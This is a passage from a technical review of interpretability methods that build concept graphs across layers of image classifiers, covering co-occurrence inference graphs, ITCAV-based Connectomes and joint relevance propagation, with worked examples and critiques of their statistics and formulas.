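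The ranking can change depending on whether the overall rate is a share of positions or a share of slots. Konforti and colleagues use positions, which gives wheel a score of 4.6 for "wheel on the road" and asphalt a score of 1.4. With slots, asphalt scores 3.8 and wheel scores zero, because wheel is equally common beneath both higher words. The ranking from slots seems more useful because it shows what distinguishes the two higher words. The difference will be much smaller in a large grid with small windows, but photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so object words could still gain a small advantage over background words throughout the graph.

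### The arrangement is only in the heatmap

Because P(t | s) is averaged over the receptive field, a link that depends on position can vanish. Suppose that "wheel on the road" always has asphalt across the bottom row of its 3 × 3 field and nowhere else. The average probability of asphalt is then one third. If asphalt also fills a third of all positions, the log ratio is zero and asphalt gets no edge.

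A version with separate probabilities for each position would find the pattern easily. Asphalt is three times as common as usual in each of the three bottom positions, which gives 3 × log 3 ≈ 3.3 for every occurrence. Its absence from the other six positions would count as further evidence.

Konforti and colleagues chose the average because separate probabilities for each position would need too many parameters. The two highest dictionaries for VGG-16 have 450 and 1,500 words, so the averaged table between them has 675,000 entries. With a receptive field of 10 × 10 positions, separate tables would have 67.5 million entries, most of them estimated from very few examples or none.

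Each arrow comes with a heatmap that adds the missing information by showing where in the higher word's receptive field the lower word tends to appear. In the example of a monkey's face, the heatmaps show where the words for the eye and the face lie within that field. This helps with arrows already in the graph, but it can't bring back a word that the algorithm left out because its average rate was unremarkable.

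A compromise would be to divide the receptive field into a few zones, such as top, middle and bottom, and estimate one table for each. This would take about two million entries for the two highest dictionaries. It would distinguish road beneath a wheel from road above it, but not finer arrangements.

### Why co-occurrence does not show cause

Even if the probabilities were estimated perfectly, a high score would not show that the word in the lower layer causes the one in the higher layer. If every wheel in the photographs stands on asphalt, the counts can be the same whether or not the later filters use the asphalt.

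The log ratio is symmetric when all the probabilities come from the same slots. P(t | s) / P(t) then equals P(s | t) / P(s), so the score between a lower word and a higher one is the same in either direction. The arrows point upwards because the network computes its layers in that order.

The graph can also omit real influences. A filter with a negative weight on sky will respond most where there is no sky. Sky then has a negative log ratio, and the graph has no arrow for it, even though sky suppresses the response. A feature that fills the same share of every receptive field has a log ratio of zero, whether or not the response depends on it.

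The rank correlations in ConceptFlow have a similar problem. Mu and colleagues call a link "backward" if it runs from a higher-level concept at an earlier filter to a lower-level concept at a later one, and "forward" otherwise. Pairs of filters with links of both types were the most common, and they suggest that concepts at different levels interact in both directions, which may help the network refine its features. But their network passes activity only forwards. Chance could also account for many of the mixed pairs, because a pair needs only one link of each type to count as mixed. If a pair had five links, each equally likely to be forward or backward, it would be mixed 94 per cent of the time.

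Co-occurrence still narrows the search for causes. In a convolutional network, the activity at a higher position depends only on its receptive field, so the cause of the higher word must lie there. A large edge score makes the lower word a good candidate, and a researcher can test it by changing the activity at the lower word's positions and checking whether the higher word still appears. The gradients that Kowal and colleagues use for their edges already measure the effect of a small change of this kind.

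## Linking clusters by gradients and relevance

A gradient is the rate at which one number in a network changes when an earlier number changes slightly. Software computes it by working backwards through the layers in between, so it depends on the learned weights. Co-occurrence counts use only which clusters appear together. Relevance methods also work backwards, but they divide up a score the network has already produced.

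### Attribution between groups in one image

Olah and colleagues combined gradients with groups of activations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They argued that researchers had studied attribution, which divides an output among the things that produced it, in isolation from techniques for visualising and simplifying a network's activity. For a single image, they rewrite one layer's activations as the sum of a few groups, six by default, and estimate how much each group contributes to a class score:

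contribution of a group ≈ Σ_i g_i × (gradient of the class score with respect to a_i),

where a_i is one activation in the layer and g_i is the part of it that belongs to the group. If a wheel group supplies 4 units to a channel with a gradient of 0.5 and 2 units to a channel with a gradient of −0.25, its contribution is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The same calculation can link groups in two hidden layers if a measure of the later group's activity takes the place of the class score.

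The formula treats the network as linear, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, wheel + asphalt − 5), and both features have an activity of 4. The neuron outputs 3. Both gradients are 1, so the formula gives each feature a contribution of 4, or 8 in total. Removing either feature would reduce the output by 3, to zero. If asphalt's activity were 0.5 instead, wheel + asphalt − 5 would be negative, so both gradients and both contributions would be zero, although raising asphalt's activity above 1 would switch the neuron on.

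Each group is also specific to one image. A wheel group from one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next, so building a class graph would require matching groups across images. The Connectome avoids this problem by forming its clusters from many photographs before it computes links.

### From TCAV to ITCAV

TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, measures how a small step towards a concept changes a class score. Kowal and colleagues extend it so that the step can also be towards or away from a concept in another hidden layer, and they take the example images from their own clusters instead of a labelled collection. They call the result interlayer testing with concept activation vectors, or ITCAV. For one edge, it works as follows:

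1. Run the image regions of the earlier concept through the network as far as the earlier layer, and do the same with random images from Broden.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points towards the concept.
3. Run each region x of the later concept through to the later layer, and measure the distance between the resulting activity, f(x), and the later concept's centre, q.
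4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the earlier layer's activity. It points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest.
5. Reverse the gradient and take its dot product with v. The result is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept would bring the activity closer to q.
6. Report the share of regions with a positive result as the edge weight.

In symbols, the score for one region is

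S(x) = −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v,

and the edge weight is the number of regions with S(x) > 0 divided by the number of regions. The centre q has one value per channel, so the later layer's activity presumably has to be averaged over the grid before the subtraction. For edges from the last selected layer to the class, Kowal and colleagues use the ordinary TCAV score, which takes the gradient of the class logit and involves no distance.

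They give two reasons for using a distance between hidden layers. It penalises channels in which a region differs from the cluster's centre, which should reduce noise, and it uses the same measure of similarity as k-means. Turning the later layer's activity into a single number also avoids computing a separate gradient for each of its values, which would take too much computation.

The CAV depends on the random images as well as on the concept. Suppose wheel regions have an average activity of (4, 4) and the random images average (1, 2), with the same spread in every direction. The best boundary is perpendicular to the difference between the two averages, (3, 2), so the CAV is about (0.83, 0.55). If the random images averaged (4, 1) instead, the CAV would be (0, 1). The first channel would have zero weight, even though wheels activate it strongly, because the random images would activate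 it just as strongly on average.

This could cause trouble with cut-out regions, because every wheel region sits on a black background, while Kowal and colleagues describe the comparison set only as random images. If these are whole photographs, the classifier can separate the two sets partly by the black surroundings, and every CAV in the layer will point partly in the direction that distinguishes cut-outs from whole photographs. Masking the random images with the same shapes would prevent this.

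### One edge, worked through

Suppose the later concept, "wheel on the road", has 40 regions, and a small step towards "wheel" brings the activity closer to the later concept's centre in 34 of them. The edge from "wheel" then has a weight of 34/40 = 0.85. This does not mean that wheels account for 85 per cent of the later concept. The weights of the edges leading to a concept don't have to add up to one, so "asphalt" could also have a weight of 0.9.

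The weight does not reflect the size of the effects. Thirty-four scores of 0.01 and six of −2 also give a weight of 0.85, although the average score is −0.29. Following TCAV, the method counts signs, which prevents a few extreme regions from dominating the result. A darker line in a Connectome therefore means a more consistent effect, not necessarily a larger one. Reporting the median score beside the share would help show the effect's size, provided all CAVs have the same length.

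Forty regions is also a small sample. If they were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the weight would run from about 0.71 to 0.93. Several regions can come from the same photograph, so the uncertainty is probably larger. Ranking an edge of 0.85 above one of 0.80 would therefore be a mistake.

### The no-effect value and the significance test

Kowal and colleagues use 0.5 to mean no effect, because a random direction is as likely to point towards the later concept as away from it. An edge of 0.15 therefore means that moving towards the earlier concept takes the activity away from the later one in 85 per cent of regions, an effect as consistent as that of a 0.85 edge but in the opposite direction.

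The method removes edges whose weights do not differ significantly from 0.5. It computes 20 more scores with different sets of random images, applies a two-sided t-test, and keeps an edge if its p-value is at most 0.05. Because the test is two-sided, it keeps edges with weights significantly below 0.5 as well as above it. The published graphs draw larger weights as darker lines, so an edge of 0.15 will look faint and unimportant. A second colour for weights below 0.5 would make these graphs much easier to read correctly.

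Testing many edges at the 5 per cent level lets some pass by chance. The average four-layer graph for ResNet50 has 10.4, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 concepts in its layers, which makes about 140 possible edges between neighbouring layers and to the class. If none were real, about seven would still pass. If the branching factor is the number of edges that arrive at each node, the reported values suggest that about 80 edges pass, so chance would explain few of them. In an all-layer graph, two neighbouring layers with 20 concepts each need 400 tests, and about 20 edges could pass by chance between those two layers alone.

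The larger problem is that the 20 scores in the t-test most likely come from 20 CAVs for the same concept, each trained against different random images, although the description is brief. If so, all 20 CAVs share the same concept regions and point in similar directions. An average score of only 0.55, or 22 regions out of 40, with a standard deviation of 0.05 would then give a t of about 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.0003. This would pass even the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

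An arbitrary handful of patches could pass in the same way, because 20 CAVs trained on those patches would also resemble each other. The value of 0.5 is an average over random directions, and a single one can score very differently. If the gradients for all 40 regions point almost the same way, nearly every direction will score close to 0 or close to 1. A better control would replace the concept's regions with many sets of randomly chosen patches and train a CAV on each set. The wheel edge would count as real only if its weight differed clearly from the weights those random sets produced.

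### Overshooting the centre

Measuring the distance to a cluster's centre can also give an edge weight of 0.5, the value for no effect, when the later concept depends entirely on the earlier one. Suppose the later layer has one channel, whose value is twice the amount of wheel, and the later concept has four regions with values of 6, 8, 10 and 12, so its centre is 9. A little more wheel raises all four values, which brings 6 and 8 closer to the centre but takes 10 and 12 further away, so the edge weight is 0.5. A feature that lowered all four values would also get 0.5.

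This happens because a k-means centre is the mean of its members, so their deviations from it sum to zero. If the layers in between were linear, only a lopsided cluster could move the weight away from 0.5. With values of 2, 2, 2 and 14, for example, the centre is 5, three of the four regions lie below it, and the weight is 0.75. Real layers are not linear, so the weights may well reflect more than how lopsided a cluster is. But a weight near 0.5 is poor evidence that two concepts are unconnected.

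The average weights are consistent with this concern. The table lists them for the standard ResNet50 and for a version trained on image-caption pairs (CLIP).

| Edges that start at | Standard ResNet50 | CLIP ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.414 | 0.417 |
| Layer 2 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Layer 3 | 0.476 | 0.563 |
| Layer 4 (to the class) | 0.917 | 0.634 |

For the standard network, the three averages between hidden layers all lie within 0.09 of 0.5, and two are below it. They would also lie near 0.5 if strong positive and negative links cancelled out, so the table doesn't prove that overshooting is the cause. The jump to 0.917 comes exactly where the method switches from distances to the class logit, which has no centre to overshoot, so these averages are weak evidence that links become stronger towards the end of the network. Comparing the two networks in the last row is safer, because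 both values are TCAV scores. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the standard network combines features less in its final layers, where object and background both strongly affect the class.

One remedy is to train a CAV for the later concept too, and test whether a step towards the earlier concept moves the activity further along the later CAV. This still gives one number for each region, so it should take about the same amount of compute. In the wheel example, if the later CAV points towards higher values, all four regions get a positive score and the edge weight is 1.

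### A missing minus sign and a threshold of one

Kowal and colleagues explain that the score should be positive when a step towards the earlier concept brings the activity closer to the later one, but their printed formula gives the opposite sign because it does not negate the gradient of the distance. For example, suppose there are two channels and nothing between the two layers, with the activity at (1, 0), the later centre at (3, 0) and a CAV of (1, 0). A step of 0.1 along the CAV reduces the distance from 2 to 1.9, so the score should be positive. However, the gradient of the distance is (−1, 0), and its dot product with the CAV is −1.

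Omitting the minus sign reverses the sign of every score. In the worked example, the number of positive regions falls from 34 to six, and the edge weight from 0.85 to 0.15. If the published graphs used the formula as printed, their darkest lines between hidden layers would connect the concepts with the most consistently negative influence on each other.

The pseudocode has the same unreversed gradient, and it counts scores above 1, whereas the main text counts scores above 0. In the two-channel case, the gradient and the CAV both have length 1, so their dot product can't exceed 1 and every edge weight would be zero, whichever sign the formula used. Gradients in a real network can be much longer, so the effect of the higher threshold depends on how strongly the layers in between amplify a change.

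The supplement Kowal and colleagues published with the conference paper has the same pseudocode, so the two printed versions do not settle the matter. The threshold of 1 is probably a misprint, because a no-effect value of 0.5 only makes sense with a threshold of 0. The missing sign could also be a misprint. The average weights cannot show which sign produced the graphs, because reversing it would turn 0.414 into 0.586 and 0.554 into 0.446, which are equally plausible. The correlation between edge weights and class scores cannot show this either, because every path includes a final TCAV link that the sign doesn't affect.

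Only the code that produced the graphs can show which version was used. Anyone using an ITCAV implementation should first test it on the two-channel case, where a correct version returns an edge weight of 1 and the printed formula returns 0.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the score for one class backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to how much each input contributed, rather than what a small change in that input would do.

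Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2 × wheel − sky), and a third feature, asphalt, has a weight of zero. On one photograph, wheel has an activity of 4, asphalt 4 and sky 1. The contributions are 8, 0 and −1, and the output is 7. The simplest way to divide the relevance is in proportion to these contributions, which gives wheel 8/7 or 114 per cent, asphalt nothing and sky −14 per cent, for a total of 100 per cent. The LRP-ε rule works this way, with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by a number close to zero. The LRP-z+ rule considers only positive contributions, so wheel gets 100 per cent and sky gets nothing.

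Xiong and colleagues follow earlier work in using LRP-z+ for the convolutional layers of VGG16 and LRP-ε for the fully connected layers. Within the convolutional layers, a feature therefore gets no share of the relevance for suppressing a later one. This keeps the results stable and easy to read, but suppressing features may have had an effect even if they are absent from the explanation.

The normalized relevance measure sets the total relevance in each layer to one. Its smallest unit is a walk, a path through the network that visits one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the product of the shares along it. The relevance of a set of neurons is the sum of the relevance of all walks that pass through it, and the sets can lie in several layers at once.

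The method assumes that each layer receives relevance only from the next one. This holds in VGG16 but not in a residual network, where skip connections bypass some layers. Xiong and colleagues handle these by adding imaginary copies of the bypassed neurons to the layers in between, but they did not test the method on a residual network.

### Joint cluster relevance

For a single image, Xiong and colleagues run k-means with k = 8 separately on the activation vectors from the first and last blocks of VGG16. They then link the clusters by calculating how much relevance passes from each late cluster to each early one, which gives 64 values. For each late cluster, they propagate relevance backwards from the class to the late layer, set it to zero outside that cluster, and continue to the early layer. Summing the relevance that arrives in each early cluster gives eight of the 64 values.

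A smaller example with two clusters per layer shows what the pairs add.

| | Late "wheel on the road" | Late "background" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early "dark curve" | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Early "grey texture" | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Grey texture has a higher total on the right than dark curves, but the pairs show that two thirds of its relevance passes through the background, while dark curves account for 0.42/0.60, or 70 per cent, of the relevance of "wheel on the road". An explanation of the early layer alone would not show these connections.

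Continuing each pass to the pixels gives a heatmap for that pair. Xiong and colleagues used these heatmaps to separate the fish from their surroundings in the goldfish and tench photographs.

Inference graphs work down from the class, so dropping a late cluster also hides its links to earlier ones. Comparing all the pairs avoids this problem. Xiong and colleagues make a similar criticism of applying concept relevance propagation layer by layer.

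Two layers with eight clusters each give 64 pairs, which are easy to check. Each further layer multiplies the number of combinations by eight and lowers their relevance, because the same total is divided among more combinations. A chain of three clusters with a relevance of 0.1 is therefore not meaningfully weaker than a pair with 0.2, and chains should only be ranked against others that cover the same layers.

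The late clusters are small because the last block of VGG16 has only 14 × 14 positions, or 7 × 7 after pooling. They contain about 25 activation vectors on average, or about six after pooling, so a cluster may be little more than one area of the photograph. Like the groups of Olah and colleagues, these clusters also belong to a single image. It would be mathematically possible to make a class graph by assigning the vectors to a dictionary shared by many images, such as the visual words of an inference graph, and averaging the relevance of each pair.

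### How well joint relevance predicts removal

Xiong and colleagues compared joint relevance with the effect of removing clusters from the network. For an early cluster A and a late cluster B, they define the joint contribution as

C = f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both),

where f is the class score. Suppose the score is 10, falls to 6 without A and falls to 5 without B. If A affects the class only through B, removing both has the same effect as removing B, and C = 10 − 6 − 5 + 5 = 4, which is the whole effect of A. If A and B affect the class by separate routes, removing both leaves a score of 1, and C is zero. The formula thus isolates the effect that passes through both clusters, at least when the effects add up as neatly as this.

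The table shows how closely several measures correlated with the joint contribution. The VGG16 results are averages over 100 random ImageNet images.

| Measure | VGG16, pairs of channels | VGG16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of separate LRP relevances | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Drop in score when both are removed | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.001 | 0.162 |

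Joint relevance is far better than the alternatives for channels, but for clusters, which are what matter in these graphs, it is only slightly better than removing both clusters. Its correlation of 0.399 with the joint contribution means that it accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation, so it can suggest which pairs to test, but those pairs still need to be tested.

The alternatives were not designed for this purpose either. Removing both clusters measures what passes through either of them, while the joint contribution measures what passes through both, so a low correlation is unsurprising. The removal test is also imperfect because it can produce activity unlike any in training.

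Results on a small fully connected network for handwritten digits suggest that joint relevance will be less accurate for longer chains. For pairs of neurons in two hidden layers, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.947 with the joint contribution. When Xiong and colleagues added an input pixel to each pair, the correlation fell to 0.447, although the correlations for the alternatives fell almost to zero.

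### What each kind of edge supports

The neuron that computes max(0, 2 × wheel − sky) also shows how the three kinds of edge can give different results. As before, wheel and asphalt each have an activity of 4, and sky has an activity of 1. Most of the photographs show wheels on asphalt.

| Earlier feature | Gradient | Relevance (LRP-ε) | Relevance (LRP-z+) | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 114% | 100% | Strong |
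| Asphalt | 0 | 0% | 0% | Strong |
| Sky | −1 | −14% | 0% | Weak or absent |

A co-occurrence edge can show a pattern in the photographs, such as asphalt appearing beneath a cluster in a later layer more often than elsewhere, but not whether the network uses that pattern.

A gradient edge describes the effect of small changes. If the sign is correct and the control is suitable, an ITCAV weight of 0.85 means that a slight step towards the earlier concept would bring the activity closer to the later concept in 85 per cent of the tested regions. The weight suits a class graph because it covers many images, but it does not show how much of the earlier concept was present or what would happen if that concept disappeared.

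For a single prediction, a relevance edge gives the percentage of the class score that passed through both an early cluster and a late cluster under the chosen rules. These percentages are easy to compare within an image, but they depend on the rules, as the two columns for sky show.

Gradients and relevance do not show whether a feature was necessary for the output. If a unit computes max(0, wheel + asphalt − 5) and both activities are 4, the two features have equal gradients and, under LRP-ε, equal shares of the relevance, but removing either one reduces the output from 3 to zero. Conversely, if max pooling keeps the larger of 4 and 3.9, the larger value receives the entire gradient, although removing it would lower the output by only 0.1.

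Disagreements between the three kinds of edge can be useful if someone computes all three for the same clusters. A strong co-occurrence edge with almost no gradient or relevance probably reflects how people photograph trucks. A consistently negative gradient with little relevance suggests suppression, which LRP-z+ would hide. If a pair has high relevance in one image but an ordinary ITCAV weight for the class, the network may have combined that image's features in an unusual way, so the image is a good candidate for a removal test.

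## Reading the graph of a whole class

A class graph is easiest to read from the top down. The nodes just below the class tend to show recognisable parts or scenes, whereas a node of diagonal lines near the input could belong to almost anything until the reader sees what it feeds into. The algorithm for inference graphs also picks nodes in this order, so each lower node is included only because it helps explain those above it.

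### The pineapple graph

Konforti and colleagues' graph for "pineapple" in VGG-16 has three visual words in each of four layers. They tagged the three in the top layer "Grassy-head", "Pineapple-body" and "Rough-textured-with(lower)-round-edge". "Grassy-head" consists mostly of vegetation words in the layer below, which trace back to words for green texture and for multiple diagonal lines. "Pineapple-body" traces back to yellow and brown textures. The researchers don't describe where "Rough-textured-with(lower)-round-edge" comes from.

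The "Vegetation" word in the third layer does not seem to be specific to pineapples. VGG-16 mistook one pineapple photograph for a swing. The graph for that photograph uses the same dictionaries, and in it a foliage word also traces back mainly to a word tagged "Vegetation". If both tags refer to the same cluster, pineapple crowns and garden bushes share a word in the third layer and have separate words only in the fourth.

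The figure illustrates each word with the six positions that the mixture model assigns to it with the highest probability. For the top two layers, it shows the whole photograph with a rectangle around the receptive field, and for the lower two it shows only the patch. Every example carries the true label of its photograph. If all six examples of "Grassy-head" came from pineapples, the word would probably be specific to the class, while a mixture of labels would suggest a feature that pineapples share with rival classes. Because the examples are the word's most probable members, they will usually look more alike than the cluster as a whole.

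A green arrow marks a distinctive word, but not necessarily an important one. If an arrow has a share of 0.20 on its left and a log ratio of 0.7 on its right, the lower word fills a fifth of the receptive field, about twice its usual rate (e^0.7 ≈ 2). An arrow with 0.02 and 2.3 would be green because its word is ten times as frequent as usual, but that word fills only a fiftieth of the field. The score is the product of the two numbers, which is 0.14 for the plain arrow and 0.046 for the green one.

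For each word, the numbers on the left add up to the share of its receptive field that the graph accounts for. If the arrows into "Grassy-head" had shares of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the graph would account for only 35 per cent of its receptive field, and words without an arrow would fill the rest.

### The jay graph

Kowal and colleagues show a smaller graph for the class "jay" in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). It has three concepts in an early convolution, four in a middle module and four in the last module.

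Two of the last four concepts show jays, with blue jays in one and other kinds in the other. ImageNet has a single label for all of them, so the training labels didn't require the network to separate them. The split shows that the two groups produce different activity in the last module, but not that the network uses the difference. Both groups must also be fairly common among the 50 photographs, or the method would have discarded one of them.

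The two bird concepts draw on bird parts, a tree branch and green leaves in the middle module, and those bird parts draw on smaller bird parts in the early convolution. The other two concepts in the last module show background, and they draw only on the branch and the leaves. Region size may partly explain why the bird concepts include scenery. In the last selected layers of ResNet50 and VGG16, the average region covers nearly half the photograph, and a region that large around a jay will often include part of the branch it is sitting on. In a graph from another network, ResNet18, the late concepts for the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, also combine a bird's head with a branch and background.

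The printed ITCAV formula is missing a minus sign, but the jay graph suggests, though it does not prove, that the code used the intended sign. In this graph, the dark lines into a background concept come from leaves and branches. With the sign reversed, they should come from concepts that lead away from the background, which leaves and branches are unlikely to do.

Both birds and scenery have strong links to the class, which gives someone auditing the network a reason to test whether it can still recognise a jay on a lawn. The graph is less helpful to someone who wants to change the network. *Granular Concept Circuits* objects that the Connectome does not fully show which components of a network correspond to its concepts, and the blue-jay node indeed has no list of channels.

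### Averages over many classes

It is easy to read too much into a single graph, so Kowal and colleagues also averaged statistics over many classes. These include the number of concepts per layer and the branching factor, which they describe as the extent to which a representation is distributed. The standard ResNet50 has a branching factor of 2.9 in the last layer. Each concept there has only one possible outgoing edge, to the class, so the branching factor must count incoming edges from the layer below.

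From this, we can calculate the share of possible edges that passed the significance test. The table shows this share for the standard ResNet50 and for the version trained on image-caption pairs (CLIP). Each share is a ratio of the published averages.

| Layer | Concepts, standard | Concepts, CLIP | Edges into each node above, standard | Edges into each node above, CLIP | Share of possible edges, standard | Share of possible edges, CLIP |
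|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 52% | 62% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 55% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 99% | 66% |

Kowal and colleagues report that branching decreases with depth in convolutional networks. In the standard ResNet50, it falls from 5.5 to 2.8 over the first three layers, but the share of possible edges that are present hardly changes. Later nodes have fewer incoming edges mainly because there are fewer concepts below them to link to.

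The two networks differ little except in the last layer. The unrounded concept counts are all whole numbers divided by 47, so the averages seem to cover 47 classes, although the list of classes has 50. If so, the standard network had 139 concepts in its last layer across all the graphs, and 137 of them had a significant link to the class. CLIP had 112, and only 74 of them did. In the first layer, CLIP had 521 concepts to the standard network's 491, a difference of 6 per cent, which is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the counts vary between classes.

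Graphs of all layers are less regular than the four-layer graphs. The branching factor ranges from 5 to 15 and falls to about 2 near the end. Edge weights follow no common trend across networks. They decline in the later layers of VGG16, drop sharply just before the final layer in MobileNetv3 (a small, efficient convolutional network) and stay steady in MViT, a transformer. In ResNet50, they stay level and then rise at the final layer. The four-layer graphs show many weakly linked concepts in early layers and a few strongly linked ones in late layers. In the graphs of all layers, this pattern holds better for the number of concepts than for the strength of the links.

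### Why ResNet50's last edges are so strong

The edges into the class have an average weight of 0.917 in the standard ResNet50 and 0.634 in CLIP. Both figures are TCAV scores, but the two networks compute their final outputs differently.

After its last block, the standard ResNet50 averages each channel over the grid and applies one linear layer. The gradient of a class's logit with respect to that block's output is therefore the same for every image. For a given CAV, either every region of a concept gets a positive score or none does, so the edge weight can only be 1 or 0. An average of 0.917 could come from eleven weights of 1 and one of 0, and does not mean that the effect was positive in 92 per cent of a concept's regions. Having only two possible values would explain why 99 per cent of these edges passed the significance test, since repeating the calculation with a slightly different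 CAV will usually give the same value.

CLIP's ResNet50 uses an attention step instead of simple averaging, and Kowal and colleagues compute its class score by comparing the image with the sentence "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The gradient can then differ between images, which allows weights between 0 and 1. Some of the gap between 0.917 and 0.634 may therefore reflect the last step of the calculation rather than how the two networks combine features. Comparing the two networks one block earlier would help, because the standard network would then have a non-linear block between the concepts and the class.

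### Convolutional networks, transformers and training methods

Kowal and colleagues found that the edges into the class are weaker and more varied in transformers than in convolutional networks. They suggest that transformers are better at giving different weights to concepts in late layers, and that this may be why they classify images more accurately.

The greater variety may partly follow from the lower average. Weights between 0 and 1 that average 0.917 cannot have a variance above 0.917 × 0.083 ≈ 0.076, while an average of 0.634 allows up to 0.232. The variance axis in Kowal and colleagues' four-layer plots runs only to 0.03, well below either limit, but weights crowded near 1 still have less room to differ. The choice of layers also matters. The ViT-b graphs stop one block before the end, so the network can still mix information between positions before it reaches the class score, whereas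 in ResNet50 only averaging and a linear layer remain after the last graphed layer.

These differences cannot explain everything, because VGG16's final edges are also strong and uniform even though it has ReLUs between its last convolution and the class. The transformers in this comparison probably differ from the convolutional networks near the output. The link to accuracy is speculation, since the networks also differ in size and training.

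In the graphs for "tow truck", more than half of the concepts in ResNet50's last two selected layers centre on the background, compared with one in MViT. Late concepts in convolutional networks also tend to cover either the whole foreground or the whole background, but those in ViT-b's graph for "snowmobile" range from small patches to entire images. Both observations come from individual graphs. A count over all 50 classes would be much more convincing and easy to make.

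Kowal and colleagues also varied how the convolutional networks were trained. They trained some on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered photographs disturb the original textures, and included a ResNet50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels and randomly shifts the colours of its images. These networks had fewer early concepts and combined them less. Kowal and colleagues think the networks learned to rely less on texture and colour because the training made them unreliable. This is plausible, and the comparison is better controlled than the one with transformers because the architecture stays the same. Sorting the early concepts into colours, textures and edges would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the SimCLR network should be missing mostly colour concepts, and the Stylized ImageNet networks mostly texture concepts.

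### How much of the pattern comes from the procedure

The Connectome's rules for dividing images and discarding clusters tend to produce many concepts near the input and few near the output, which could explain much of the fall from 10.4 concepts to 3.0.

The method's steps may also help to produce the two concepts that many networks end with, which Kowal and colleagues describe as typically the foreground and background of an ImageNet class. The first cut divides each photograph into at least two regions, and the most obvious way to divide a photograph of a tow truck in two is to separate the truck from its surroundings. The pruning rule then keeps only groups that recur across many photographs. The method can keep more than two concepts, as the jay graph shows with two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, but it could hardly show that a network treats a photograph as a single whole.

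Kowal and colleagues instead attribute the larger number of early concepts to classes sharing low-level features such as colours and textures. A graph built from photographs of one class can't show whether other classes share its features. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the early concepts for "tow truck" match those for "church".

In graphs of all layers, the number of concepts peaks about a third of the way through the network and is lower near the input. The rules alone do not explain the lower early counts. The cutoff grows more slowly than the number of regions, so the count should rise all the way to the first layer. With 5,000 regions, for example, the 25 clusters would average 200 members each, while the cutoff would be about 89. The early counts may be lower because the first layers distinguish fewer kinds of pattern, or because most of their regions fall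 into a few very large clusters.

An untrained network with random weights would make a good control. If the same photographs and rules produced about ten concepts in the first selected layer and three in the last, the drop would be weak evidence about what networks learn. Taking an equal number of regions from every layer before clustering would remove the effect of the cutoff more directly.

The inference graph for pineapples is another reason not to treat "about two concepts" as a property of late layers. It has separate words for the leafy crown and the body in a late layer of VGG-16, where a Connectome might well show one concept for the whole fruit. The two methods find parts at different scales because the inference graph clusters single positions, while the Connectome clusters large regions.

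### Local words and class-specific clusters

Inference graphs also let readers compare layers by how closely their clusters correspond to classes. Konforti and colleagues measured the distances between all the cluster centres in a layer and arranged them in a square table, with the clusters ordered by their most common class. If clusters of the same class lie close together, the table has blocks of small distances along its diagonal.

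In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, blocks emerge in the third to fifth layers, which means clusters of the same class become more alike. In ResNet20, a convolutional network trained on the same data, no blocks appear even at the top. Its clusters still mix different classes, and even the most common class makes up a relatively small share of each.

Together, these mixed clusters carry nearly all the information that the network uses for classification. When Konforti and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the histogram of visual words in ResNet20's final convolutional layer, its error came close to the network's own 8.8 per cent. About 50 words were enough for this layer, though earlier layers benefited from a larger dictionary. A wheel word might occur on cars, trucks and aeroplanes, and a wing word on birds and aeroplanes, so a photograph with both probably shows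 an aeroplane.

This fits the pineapple graph, in which the class depends on several words from different parts of the image. It also means that the top nodes of a convolutional network's inference graph are more likely to show parts and textures than only whole objects, such as pineapples.

The contrast between the two networks is less stark than it looks. A cluster in the fully connected network contains the activity for entire images, while a cluster in ResNet20 contains single positions, many of which show sky or grass. Averaging ResNet20's activation vectors over the grid and clustering the averages would allow a fairer comparison. Those clusters would probably be much purer in the last layer, because a linear classifier can already separate the classes there.

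A convolutional network need not form global features even when its receptive fields cover the whole image, but a transformer seems more likely to form them. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) links compact concept dictionaries across layers in an "Interlayer Concept Graph". It reports that features without a clear location are rare in early layers and more common in later ones, where the network has mixed information from the whole image. In the early layers, most of these features belong to the class token, an extra position that some transformers use to collect information for the prediction.

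### Where memorization occurs

A network can memorize an unusual training image instead of learning a pattern that also applies to other images. *SIGN* found that fully connected networks do this mostly in a single middle layer. Following an image's path through the clusters would be a natural way to look for memorization, because an odd-looking car has to join the other cars somewhere between the input and the class.

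*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* places memorization mostly in the deeper layers and finds that early layers change little. When the researchers returned the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training, before much memorization had occurred, the network again did better on new images. This intervention is stronger evidence of where memorization happens than a pattern in clusters, although it doesn't rule out a middle layer in the networks that *SIGN* examined. Memorization could also depend on a few neurons scattered over many layers, in which case a graph that groups each layer's activity into large clusters might miss it.

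Neither result shows that a particular layer of VGG16 is responsible for memorized images. A class graph shows what many photographs have in common, so rare images have little influence on it anyway. Studying an image that the network may have memorized requires a separate graph for that image.

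## Tracing the decision on a single image

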